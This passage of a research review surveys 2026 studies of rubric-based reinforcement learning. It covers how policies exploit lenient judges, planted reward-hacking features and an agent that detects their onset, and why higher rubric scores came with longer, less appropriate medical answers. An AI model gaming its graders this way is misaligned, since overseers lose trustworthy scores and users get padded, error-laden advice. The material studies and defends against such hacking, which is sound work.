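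Their remedy, also called MetaRubric, has the judge score each criterion three times, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three scores. The method also rewards concise and relevant answers, tests whether a small model can answer questions from the text, and revises the rubric during training. With Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 13.0 for accuracy on the hard subset of HealthBench, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, so they account for only part of the gain. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 13.3 without the new reward. With one run per method, these differences are too small to show that the checks are worth their complexity.

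### The self-internalization gap

The exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no judge. It compares how the policy writes with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy finds each of those answers, once with the rubric still in view and once with only the patient's or student's question. The measure uses log-probabilities, averaged over the tokens of an answer so that long and short answers are comparable:

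gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

If an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, the gap is −0.4, so each token is on average about two-thirds as likely without the rubric. A gap near zero means the policy already tends to write from the question alone what it would write if it could read the rubric.

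In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the checkpoint that the panel scored highest. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped narrowing or widened again after the middle of training, but the training reward did not indicate that training should stop.

Stopping when the gap was smallest had a small benefit. Across the three policy sizes trained with GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the checkpoints chosen this way scored at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the best panel score. The checkpoints with the highest training reward scored between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best. The benefit would presumably grow in a longer run if the policy kept deteriorating.

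Two checks support the measure. The panel's scores for answers written with the rubric visible stayed high throughout, so the gap probably did not shrink because the policy became worse at following the rubric. The gap also stopped closing in the runs with weak judges, where answers grew more, so it probably did not shrink because longer answers made the average token more predictable.

In the first check, the medical base model scored 0.75 with the panel before any training when it could read the criteria. Without the criteria, the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The base model could therefore already produce most of the required content but lacked information about which items a rubric would list. This also limits the gap's use as a warning signal, because the gap measures how close the policy has come to writing for the rubric and would keep improving even if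 the rubric listed the wrong items.

### Why some inaccurate judges do little harm

GPT-4o-mini is old by 2026 standards, and a cheap judge need not be this weak. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters on health, legal and financial rubrics. They selected twelve judges for training and had three frontier models score the resulting policies. Averaged over all tests of the largest policy, training with the open-weight Gemma 4 26B achieved 95% of the improvement from the best judge in each test. They chose Gemma after seeing the results, so the 95% is somewhat inflated. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6.

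Agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict how well a judge would train a policy. On the hard subset of HealthBench, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement, 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, but the policy trained with Qwen3 8B scored lower than it had before training. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, which can't show what happens once a policy starts adapting to a judge's mistakes. They did not test which mistakes a policy can exploit.

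Wang, Hao and colleagues studied that question in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) by planting the mistakes themselves. Their system, CHERRL, uses two copies of Qwen3.5-27B as judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and this clean score is the measure of quality. The other adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has one particular irrelevant feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the sum. Because CHERRL records the score and the bonus separately, the researchers can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus.

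The planted features were favoured words, such as variations on "empower", warm closing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. The group trained with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They counted hacking as starting at the step where the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Six of the eight runs reached that point. The policy never adopted warm closings on VerInstruct or the three-part format on HealthBench, probably because it rarely wrote them in those settings.

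Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the feature accompanied good answers early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in answers with a clean score above 0.5 divided by the odds in the rest. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 0.5 means the odds are half as high among good answers.

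| Training data | Planted feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| VerInstruct | three-part format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| HealthBench | favoured words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| HealthBench | warm closing | 1.02 | step 68 |
| VerInstruct | favoured words | 1.09 | step 116 |

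When a feature tends to appear in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, so the policy produces it more often and gets the bonus sooner. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, and the policy took several hundred steps to learn to use it to get the bonus. There were only six runs, and the order isn't perfect. The size of the bonus also matters, since raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 brought the onset for favoured words on HealthBench forward from step 133 to step 70.

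Once hacking starts, how fast it spreads appears to depend on how easily the policy can produce the feature. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked for each feature, the untrained policy produced the three-part format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%.

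By this account, the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued should be easy to discover and exploit. An answer that meets half of a compound criterion, or stays on the criterion's topic, will often be fairly good, and writing one takes no special skill. However, the planted features are cruder than these errors, and no CHERRL run tested a judge that was merely too lenient.

The planted features lowered HealthBench scores by different amounts. The base model scored 42.8, and a policy trained without a planted feature scored 47.4. The policy that learned to use favoured words scored 44.4 and the one that learned to add warm closings scored 43.2, so both lost most of the gain from training. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, well below the base model.

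Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find the onset of hacking from training logs. It can read prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the clean score or the planted feature. It compares early and late answers, hypothesizes what has changed, counts how often that feature appears at different steps, and narrows down when the feature began to spread. Using Qwen3.5-plus, the agent detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimates were 20 steps from the reference onset on average, and most of the total error came from the slow-spreading format run. A simpler monitor that used the same model to read samples from 16 evenly spaced steps missed the hacking in three runs.

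Each search cost about five cents, so such an agent is affordable to use routinely. However, all six runs in the evaluation contained hacking, so it didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on runs without hacking. The features also leave visible traces that a program can count, but a policy that meets half of each criterion would be harder to catch this way.

### What a panel of models can and cannot establish

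Most of these findings treat stronger language models as the reference for what an answer contains. To test that assumption, Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain. They report macro-F1, which scores a grader separately on the criteria the experts passed and the criteria they failed, then averages the two scores. A perfect score is 100.

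| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

A score around 80 is roughly what one expert would get when compared with another, based on the agreement rates Mahmoud and colleagues cite for similar tasks. In finance, *FinResearchBench II* (2026) reports that a three-model panel agreed with experienced analysts on 84.8% of verdicts, while the analysts agreed with one another on 81.1%. A panel is therefore a reasonable substitute for an expert grader on ordinary answers.

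The gap between a training judge's scores and a stronger judge's is better evidence of trends than of levels. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tracks hacking by comparing a training judge with one stronger judge, points out that a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow. The widening gap under GPT-4o-mini is therefore strong evidence of hacking, and the experts also rated GPT-4o-mini the least accurate of the graders.

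The 15% to 28% exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B is harder to interpret. Measured against the experts, that judge did as well as the panel members, so when the panel rejects credit the judge gave, the panel may be wrong. The claim that some hacking remains even with a strong judge rests on these disagreements, and the expert comparison can't show how many are errors by the judge.

The expert comparison also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were not trained against these judges. A policy that learns to satisfy a lenient judge may also learn to write things that mislead the panel, and a comparison on ordinary answers would not detect this.

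Using several models gives only limited protection against such errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges from different companies on nine sets of human-labelled answers. One judge, Jev, is a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong on a graded scale, language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors had been independent. Pooling the judges' verdicts never gave a statistically clear improvement over the most accurate single judge. Unanimous agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence than unanimous agreement among three independent graders. Better-worded criteria may not help either, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made model judges agree more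 with one another but not with humans.

Because the panel applies the same rubric as the training judge, it can't detect a fault that no criterion covers. When the strong judge was used in training, the panel confirmed most of the policy's gains, but judges working without the rubric preferred the base model.

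## Training with a strong judge: longer answers, more claims and lower overall ratings

In the second half of their study, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for damage that a more accurate judge can't prevent. On 500 prompts, they compared the base model with the final version of the medical policy they had trained using the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

### Judging the same answers with and without the rubric

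The three models of the reference panel judged each pair of answers with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. The judges and the answers were the same both times, so the reversal must come from the criteria the judges applied.

Both percentages come from the paper's text. Its table of counts leaves out prompts where either vote was a tie, and on the remaining 432 the shares are slightly higher, at 86.3% and 82.2%.

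| | Base model preferred without the rubric | Trained policy preferred without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Base model preferred with the rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained policy preferred with the rubric | 304 | 69 |

Rubric-based and rubric-free judging agree on only 27.8% of these prompts. In nearly all the disagreements, the rubric favours the trained model and the rubric-free judges favour the base model. When the rubric favours the base model, the rubric-free judges almost always do too.

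The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall score, with no prescribed weights for the qualities. They rated every pair in both orders, which cancels any preference for the answer shown first.

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
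| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and it is the quality closest to what presence criteria measure. All three judges preferred the base model overall: GPT-5.4 on 73.0% of prompts, Gemini on 72.4% and Claude on 68.0%.

Ratings fell in all four training runs, including the two with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini.

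| Run | Final length, relative to base model | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

With the strong judge, answers grew about 40% less in medicine and nearly 60% less in science than with the weak judge. The fall in the overall rating was 58% smaller in medicine and 81% smaller in science. By this comparison, the weak judge's extra errors caused more than half of the fall in its runs, although the exact share is uncertain with only one run per condition. The strong judge also makes some errors, so the rubric may not explain all of the remaining fall. Even in the science run with the strong judge, where the rating fell least, the trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its base model.

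Answers grew more in the medical run with the strong judge than in the science run with the weak one, but ratings fell further in the science run, so length alone doesn't explain the lower ratings.

### What the criteria ask for

To find out what the rubrics rewarded, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts (about 26 per prompt) by what the judge has to check. For each category, the table gives a shortened example, its share of the rubric weight, and how much of that weight the answers earned before and after training.

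| Category | Example | Share of weight | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List of items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific statement | States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Disclaimer | Advises consulting a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
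| Style | Uses clear, jargon-free language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Constraint | Does not fabricate eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All avoidance criteria** | | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither group. Overall, the share of the weight that answers earned rose by 14.9 points on presence criteria and fell by 2.0 points on avoidance criteria.

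Disclaimers rose most, by 34.9 points. Advice to see a doctor suits almost any medical question and takes one sentence to write, so a policy can learn to add it everywhere. But disclaimers carry little weight. Multiplying each category's change by its weight gives its contribution to the total gain of 13.5 points: about 6.2 for specific statements, 3.2 for lists and 2.9 for disclaimers. Most of the gain came from medical content, and only about a fifth from standard warnings. The decline on avoidance criteria lowered the total by about 0.2 points, too little to offset even a small gain elsewhere.

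Mahmoud and colleagues count style criteria as presence, but an answer meets the style example in the table partly by avoiding jargon, so the boundary between presence and avoidance isn't sharp. Even if all the style criteria were counted as avoidance, presence would still hold about 79% of the weight.

Grading with the rubric, the panel of three models judged the correctness criteria met slightly more often after training. When the same models rated factual correctness without the rubric, they scored the trained policy lower, and its answers contained more false claims in a separate count. On a given prompt, meeting these criteria had almost no correlation with the number of false claims (+0.04). This may be because many of the criteria concern a single fact instead of the whole answer, or because a judge working through 26 criteria in one call overlooks errors. Giving more weight to the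 existing correctness criteria might therefore help less than their wording would lead one to expect.

### More false claims at the same error rate

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts across eight checkpoints to test whether length and errors rose along with the number of criteria met. They measured length on 500 prompts and counted factual claims on 200 of them.

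| Correlation with | Presence criteria met | Avoidance criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | +0.525 | −0.005 |
| Number of claims | +0.439 | +0.004 |
| Number of incorrect claims | +0.204 | −0.078 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.008 | −0.122 |

As the policy met more presence criteria on a prompt, it made more claims and more incorrect ones, but the share of claims that were incorrect stayed the same. For example, if 10% of claims are wrong regardless of length, an answer with 20 claims contains 2 errors and one with 50 claims contains 5.

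This matters for interpreting the fall in factual correctness, because the rubric-free judges rate it by counting errors. An answer with one or two incorrect claims gets a 5, one with three or four gets a 3, and one with five or more gets a 1. In the invented case, the rating would drop from 5 to 1 with no change in the error rate. The measured drop of 0.85 could therefore occur even if the policy is as accurate per claim as before. A patient still has reason to prefer the shorter answer, since each false statement is another chance to act on bad advice. But the longer answer also contains 45 true claims instead of 18, a benefit the judges record under completeness rather than factual correctness.

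A simpler analysis that pools all prompts and checkpoints would have missed the rise in errors. The invented figures below show why.

| Prompt | Stage of training | Criteria met | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | early | 60% | 1 |
| Easy | late | 80% | 2 |
| Hard | early | 20% | 4 |
| Hard | late | 40% | 5 |

On each prompt, the number of criteria met and the number of errors both rise during training. Across all four rows, though, the correlation is −0.71, because answers to the hard prompt meet fewer criteria and contain more errors at both stages. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, in the pooled data, answers meeting more criteria seemed to have no more errors, or even fewer. They avoided the problem by subtracting each prompt's average across checkpoints, which leaves only the changes during training.

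This correction removes differences between prompts, but it keeps any trend that all prompts share. Length and the share of presence criteria met both rose during training, and two quantities that rise together will correlate even if neither affects the other. This seems to have happened here, since meeting disclaimer criteria correlates with incorrect claims (+0.185) slightly more than meeting criteria for specific statements does (+0.158), even though advice to see a doctor is rarely false. The correlations for avoidance criteria may likewise be near zero because the share of those criteria met barely changed. Subtracting each checkpoint's average as well would have been a stricter test.

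The contrast between presence and avoidance criteria also appears when no policy is learning from the scores. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of replies to people in crisis, compared three attempts by the same model at the same task. The model tended to score higher on the attempts in which it wrote more, with a correlation of 0.26. Across all models' replies to a task, the correlation between length and score was 0.43, but for the criteria on avoiding harm it was −0.04.

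*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) varied length directly by asking two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical cases in Chinese. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, the rubric score rose by 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. A Chinese character carries more content than an English letter, so this rate doesn't transfer to English answers. Asking for detail changed what the models said as well as how much they wrote, so the result is a poor measure of any bias in the judge, though it gives a fair idea of what a policy gains by elaborating.

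### The same policy on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their analysis on HealthBench, which gives more weight to avoidance criteria. Most effects were in the same direction but smaller. The safety rating, however, rose slightly, by 0.03, instead of falling. The last row below uses majority votes and leaves out ties.

| | RubricHub, medicine | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on presence criteria | 90.2% | 76.1% |
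| Weight on avoidance criteria | 8.6% | 22.5% |
| Change in presence criteria met | +14.9 points | +8.7 points |
| Change in avoidance criteria met | −2.0 points | −0.3 points |
| Final length, relative to base model | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Change in overall rating | −1.02 | −0.24 |
| Rubric-free judges prefer base model | 82.2% | 56.7% |

The researchers describe the smaller effects as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But they only tested existing policies on HealthBench's questions and didn't train a new one on it, so the comparison can't show whether training on more avoidance criteria would limit the damage.

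The balance of the HealthBench rubrics can't explain the smaller changes in length and overall rating. Neither the policy nor the rubric-free judges have access to those rubrics, so both results would be the same if HealthBench had no avoidance criteria. The difference must come from the questions. The replication does show that the policy's new behavior carries over to questions from another source, and that criteria written by physicians also reward it.

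### Repeats by other groups

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each condition only once, but two other groups have since reported similar reversals.

As a baseline for their own method, Ryu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same medical collection with a different judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Satisfaction of presence criteria rose by 15.0 points and satisfaction of avoidance criteria fell by 3.2, close to the changes in the original run. Answers grew to 3.8 times the length of the base model's. GPT-5.4, using the rubric-free prompt of Mahmoud and colleagues, preferred the trained policy in only 3.1% of comparisons. In science, answers grew to 1.7 times the base length and the trained policy won 38.6% of comparisons, nearly the same as in the earlier run with the strong judge.

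One of their examples shows some of the added text. A user asks whether allergies cause coughing and which medicine would help. The trained policy answers, signs off as "Qwen", and then starts again with an "Additional Note" and a section of "Detailed Information". It names the antihistamine cetirizine in four places before the text breaks off mid-sentence.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a different base model, Qwen3-4B, with three seeds, another rubric-free prompt and two other judges. Each percentage is the share of decided comparisons in which that judge preferred the base model.

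| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges preferred the base model, though DeepSeek's verdict varied considerably between seeds. In science, the two judges gave almost opposite verdicts on the same answers. Both preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing. The reversal is well supported for medical advice, but it isn't a general consequence of training on rubrics. The science results also show that one rubric-free judge can be a poor substitute for another.

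### How much depends on the judges' instructions

The instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues gave their rubric-free judges were not neutral about length. The judges were told to count specific false claims and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is close to how the trained policy's answers differ from the base model's, but the instruction applied only loosely because the base model was seldom fully accurate. Its average of 4.85 for factual correctness corresponds to one or two minor errors.

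The rating scales also count padding twice, because the description of a middling relevance score mentions padding as well as drift. On completeness, factual correctness and safety alone, the trained policy averages 5.08 and the base model 5.06. On HealthBench, the same average rises by 0.15 after training. Whether the answers became worse therefore depends on how much a reader minds the extra text. Most people with a medical question probably do mind an answer nearly three times as long, but the ratings alone can't show how much.

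Results from Ryu and colleagues show how strongly the prompt can affect the outcome. They compared several policies with the base model, first using the prompt of Mahmoud and colleagues and then one from an earlier study. The first three policies in the table trained on rewards that combined coverage with a check on each sentence's quality.

| Reward | Average length in characters | Wins, original prompt | Wins, second prompt |
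|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, plus necessity and correctness of each sentence | 3,533 | 68.0% | 84.8% |
| Coverage, plus criteria written before training | 6,748 | 20.7% | 88.6% |
| Coverage, plus criteria written during training | 6,699 | 14.3% | 65.2% |
| Coverage only | 9,195 | 3.1% | not reported |

The two policies with answers of about 6,700 characters lost badly under one prompt and won clearly under the other. Their answers were 2.8 times as long as the base model's, the same growth as in the medical run with the strong judge. Their rewards had discouraged some unnecessary and false content, so a policy trained on coverage alone might have gained less from the change of prompt. Ryu and colleagues don't report how such a policy did under the second prompt, which is the most important result missing from this debate.

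The original prompt evidently doesn't lead judges to reject every longer answer, which weakens the objection. The policy in the first row of the same table wrote answers 45% longer than the base model's and still won 68% of comparisons under that prompt.

The known biases of judge models don't explain the preference for the base model either. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the judges favoured longer answers by an average of 4.7 points more than human annotators did. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases. A bias like this would have helped the trained policy, which wrote longer answers.

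The preference for length may be weaker in current models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no such preference in 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, although its authors warn against generalising beyond their test. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated padding from completeness by comparing answers with padded and shortened versions. Three of the judges tended to prefer the padded version, while a Claude model slightly preferred the original. If a dislike of padding had decided the medical comparison, we might expect Claude to have favoured the base model more strongly than the other two panel members did, but it favoured it the least.

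### What people prefer

None of these comparisons measured which medical answers people preferred. Mahmoud and colleagues used expert labels for verdicts on single criteria, which can't show whether the rubric-free judges' overall preferences match those of doctors or patients.

The nearest human evidence comes from another field, research planning. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, using rubrics that a model had extracted from published papers. They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgements. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for 2.

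Differences in training probably help explain why this result seems to contradict the medical one. In early experiments, Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer, so they penalised any final plan over 750 words. Their grader credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also violated none of seven general guidelines, on matters such as overlooked flaws and wasted effort. They also chose a checkpoint from before a stronger judge's scores began to diverge from the training judge's. Their study shows that people can prefer the output of rubric training when the training limits length and penalises faults.

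Even so, the experts preferred the trained model in only 36.4% of comparisons on feasibility, which the instructions defined as having fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity. They preferred it in 77.1% on addressing the stated requirements. This resembles the medical results, where completeness improved and conciseness worsened, but the effect is milder.

Goel and colleagues also had a panel of frontier models make the same comparisons. The panel's agreement with the experts' majority was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Model judges can therefore detect an average difference between two policies even if they often disagree with people about a particular pair. This supports using the 78.4% as evidence of the direction of the preference, but it is a doubtful estimate of how many patients would prefer the shorter answer.

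### Whether the balance of criteria is the cause

Mahmoud and colleagues say the imbalance between presence and avoidance criteria is a plausible mechanism, but that their analysis doesn't establish it. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the rubric weight throughout, so the experiment can't show what would have happened at 70% or 50%.

The results fit the mechanism well. The policy improved on the criteria that carried most of the weight, and its decline on avoidance criteria had almost no effect on its reward. The arithmetic in the worked example about iron tablets would lead us to expect the same. But the results would also fit a different cause, which is that gains on some criteria compensate for losses on others in a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the reversal mainly to this compensation, based on experiments that kept the wording of the criteria and changed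 only how the scores combine.

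## Clinical advice trained on a weighted sum: higher coverage, less appropriate answers

The main experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* test the compensation explanation on clinical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical questions, with three seeds per method. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, judged answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the finished policies.

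The paper reports two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the share of rubric weight that the answers satisfy on the criteria physicians wrote for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on 34 consensus criteria, which recur across conversations and check whether the answer handles the main decision well, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. The policy trained on neither set of criteria, so coverage is not the training reward, although the paper treats it as the quantity that training optimises.

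| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |

The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's runs and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, more than half of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps. Lost medical knowledge can explain little of the drop, because on MedQA, a medical exam with an answer key, the smaller model's score fell only from 65.2 to 62.6 and the larger model's hardly changed.

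### "My baby has a fever"

One HealthBench user writes only these five words. Two consensus criteria apply, each worth 5 points. One requires the answer to convey enough urgency without alarming the parent, and warns against an emergency referral so wordy or indirect that it could distract from seeking care. The other requires the answer either to ask for the information needed to tell whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give conditional advice for the likely situations.

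The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and met neither criterion. A policy trained with the researchers' alternative reward, ProRubric, replied with 5,277 characters and met both. A few sentences could have met both criteria, since neither rewards breadth.

This case isn't typical. The researchers picked it because very short prompts show the problem most clearly. It also shows that appropriateness partly measures length directly, because a referral with the right content can fail for being too wordy.

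### How easy criteria make up for a missed decision

As in the burn example, points for easy criteria can offset a serious omission. The rubric below is invented for the fever prompt.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how old the baby is | 5 | met | met |
| Says that a fever under three months of age needs medical care the same day | 10 | met | not met |
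| Names warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 5 | met | met |
| Suggests offering fluids often | 4 | not met | met |
| Suggests light clothing | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | not met | met |

Both answers score 20 of 30 points, or 0.67. The long answer loses 10 points for leaving out the rule about young babies but gains 10 for its advice on home care.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that decision theorists call a scoring method compensatory if a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. In a non-compensatory method, a low score on a critical criterion limits the total.

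Under a weighted sum, making a criterion more likely to be met raises the expected reward in proportion to its weight, however hard the criterion is. Almost any language model can remind a parent about fluids, but judging how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks. If the two criteria carry similar weights, the policy gains reward fastest by adding reminders. The researchers argue that the reward favours this behaviour, but they don't claim to prove that GRPO will produce it.

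*FACES* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, measured how often a weighted sum favours a bad answer because its other scores compensate. It counted an answer as a critical failure if its score for strategy or outcome fell in the bottom quarter. With a weighted sum, a critical failure received the highest advantage in 14.9% of 369 groups of answers. A gated sum, which withholds credit when a key score is poor, reduced this to 11.1%, removing only about a quarter of the cases.

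### Editing answers before any training

If the incentive exists, it should be visible in the reward before any training. The researchers edited the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the weighted-sum reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
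| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Add correct material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |

Naming an item raises the reward substantially. Adding a needless test or deleting the key advice changes the reward no more than paraphrasing the answer does. If these effects are additive, an answer that drops its most important recommendation and names one more item gains about 6 points.

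The researchers conclude that training on this reward produces recognisable names rather than substance. The last row, from a later part of their paper, complicates this conclusion because adding real content raises the reward three times as much as adding a name. A policy can therefore raise its reward with long, accurate but unrequested explanations as well as with empty mentions.

### Making criteria hold together

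Conjunctive grouping sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it holds. Write q for a criterion's result, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion or avoids the fault it describes, and 0 otherwise. Then

group score = product of q over the criteria in the group

group weight = sum of |w| over the criteria in the group

R = sum of (group weight × group score) / sum of group weights

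Suppose the first three criteria for the feverish baby form an urgency group with a weight of 20, and the other three form a home-care group with a weight of 10. The short answer completes the urgency group and still scores 20/30, or 0.67. The long answer completes only the home-care group, so its score drops to 10/30, or 0.33.

Grouping also changes how much the policy gains from meeting each criterion more often. Suppose the policy asks about age in 90% of its answers, gives the rule about young babies in 20% and names warning signs in 80%, each independently of the others. The table shows how much the expected reward rises when one of these probabilities increases by 10 percentage points.

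| Criterion that becomes more likely | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about young babies | +0.033 | +0.048 |
| Warning signs | +0.017 | +0.012 |

Under the sum, improving on the rule raises the reward twice as much as improving on the warning signs. Grouping increases that ratio to four, because when the group doesn't count, the rule is usually the reason.

A drawback of large groups is that the policy may rarely complete them. If it meets each of ten criteria 80% of the time, it completes the group in only 11% of its answers. GRPO may then have no differences in score to learn from.

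Before training, ProRubric uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which gives a condition for withholding all credit. One original rubric, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four paragraphs, on recognising an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), the expected examinations (36) and clear communication (20).

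The formula multiplies the verdicts, but the training judge reads each paragraph of criteria and returns a single verdict. The method therefore depends on the judge passing an answer only when it meets every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often pass a compound criterion when an answer meets only part of it. With eight criteria per paragraph in this example, the judge is probably assessing whether the answer handles the subject well overall, which is less strict than the formula.

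### The same criteria under different rewards

ProRubric rewrites the criteria, so it can't show what grouping does by itself. The researchers also trained on verbatim groups, which keep the original wording and add only an instruction to the judge that all the criteria in a group must hold. Another run used implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one overall rating.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
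|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Verbatim groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Verbatim grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost, about 32%, while the overall rating and ProRubric each recovered about 38%. None of these rewards reduced coverage relative to the weighted sum. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 29.5 under the weighted sum, 40.9 with verbatim groups, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall rating. How the verdicts combine clearly matters, but every alternative still left the policy well below its base model.

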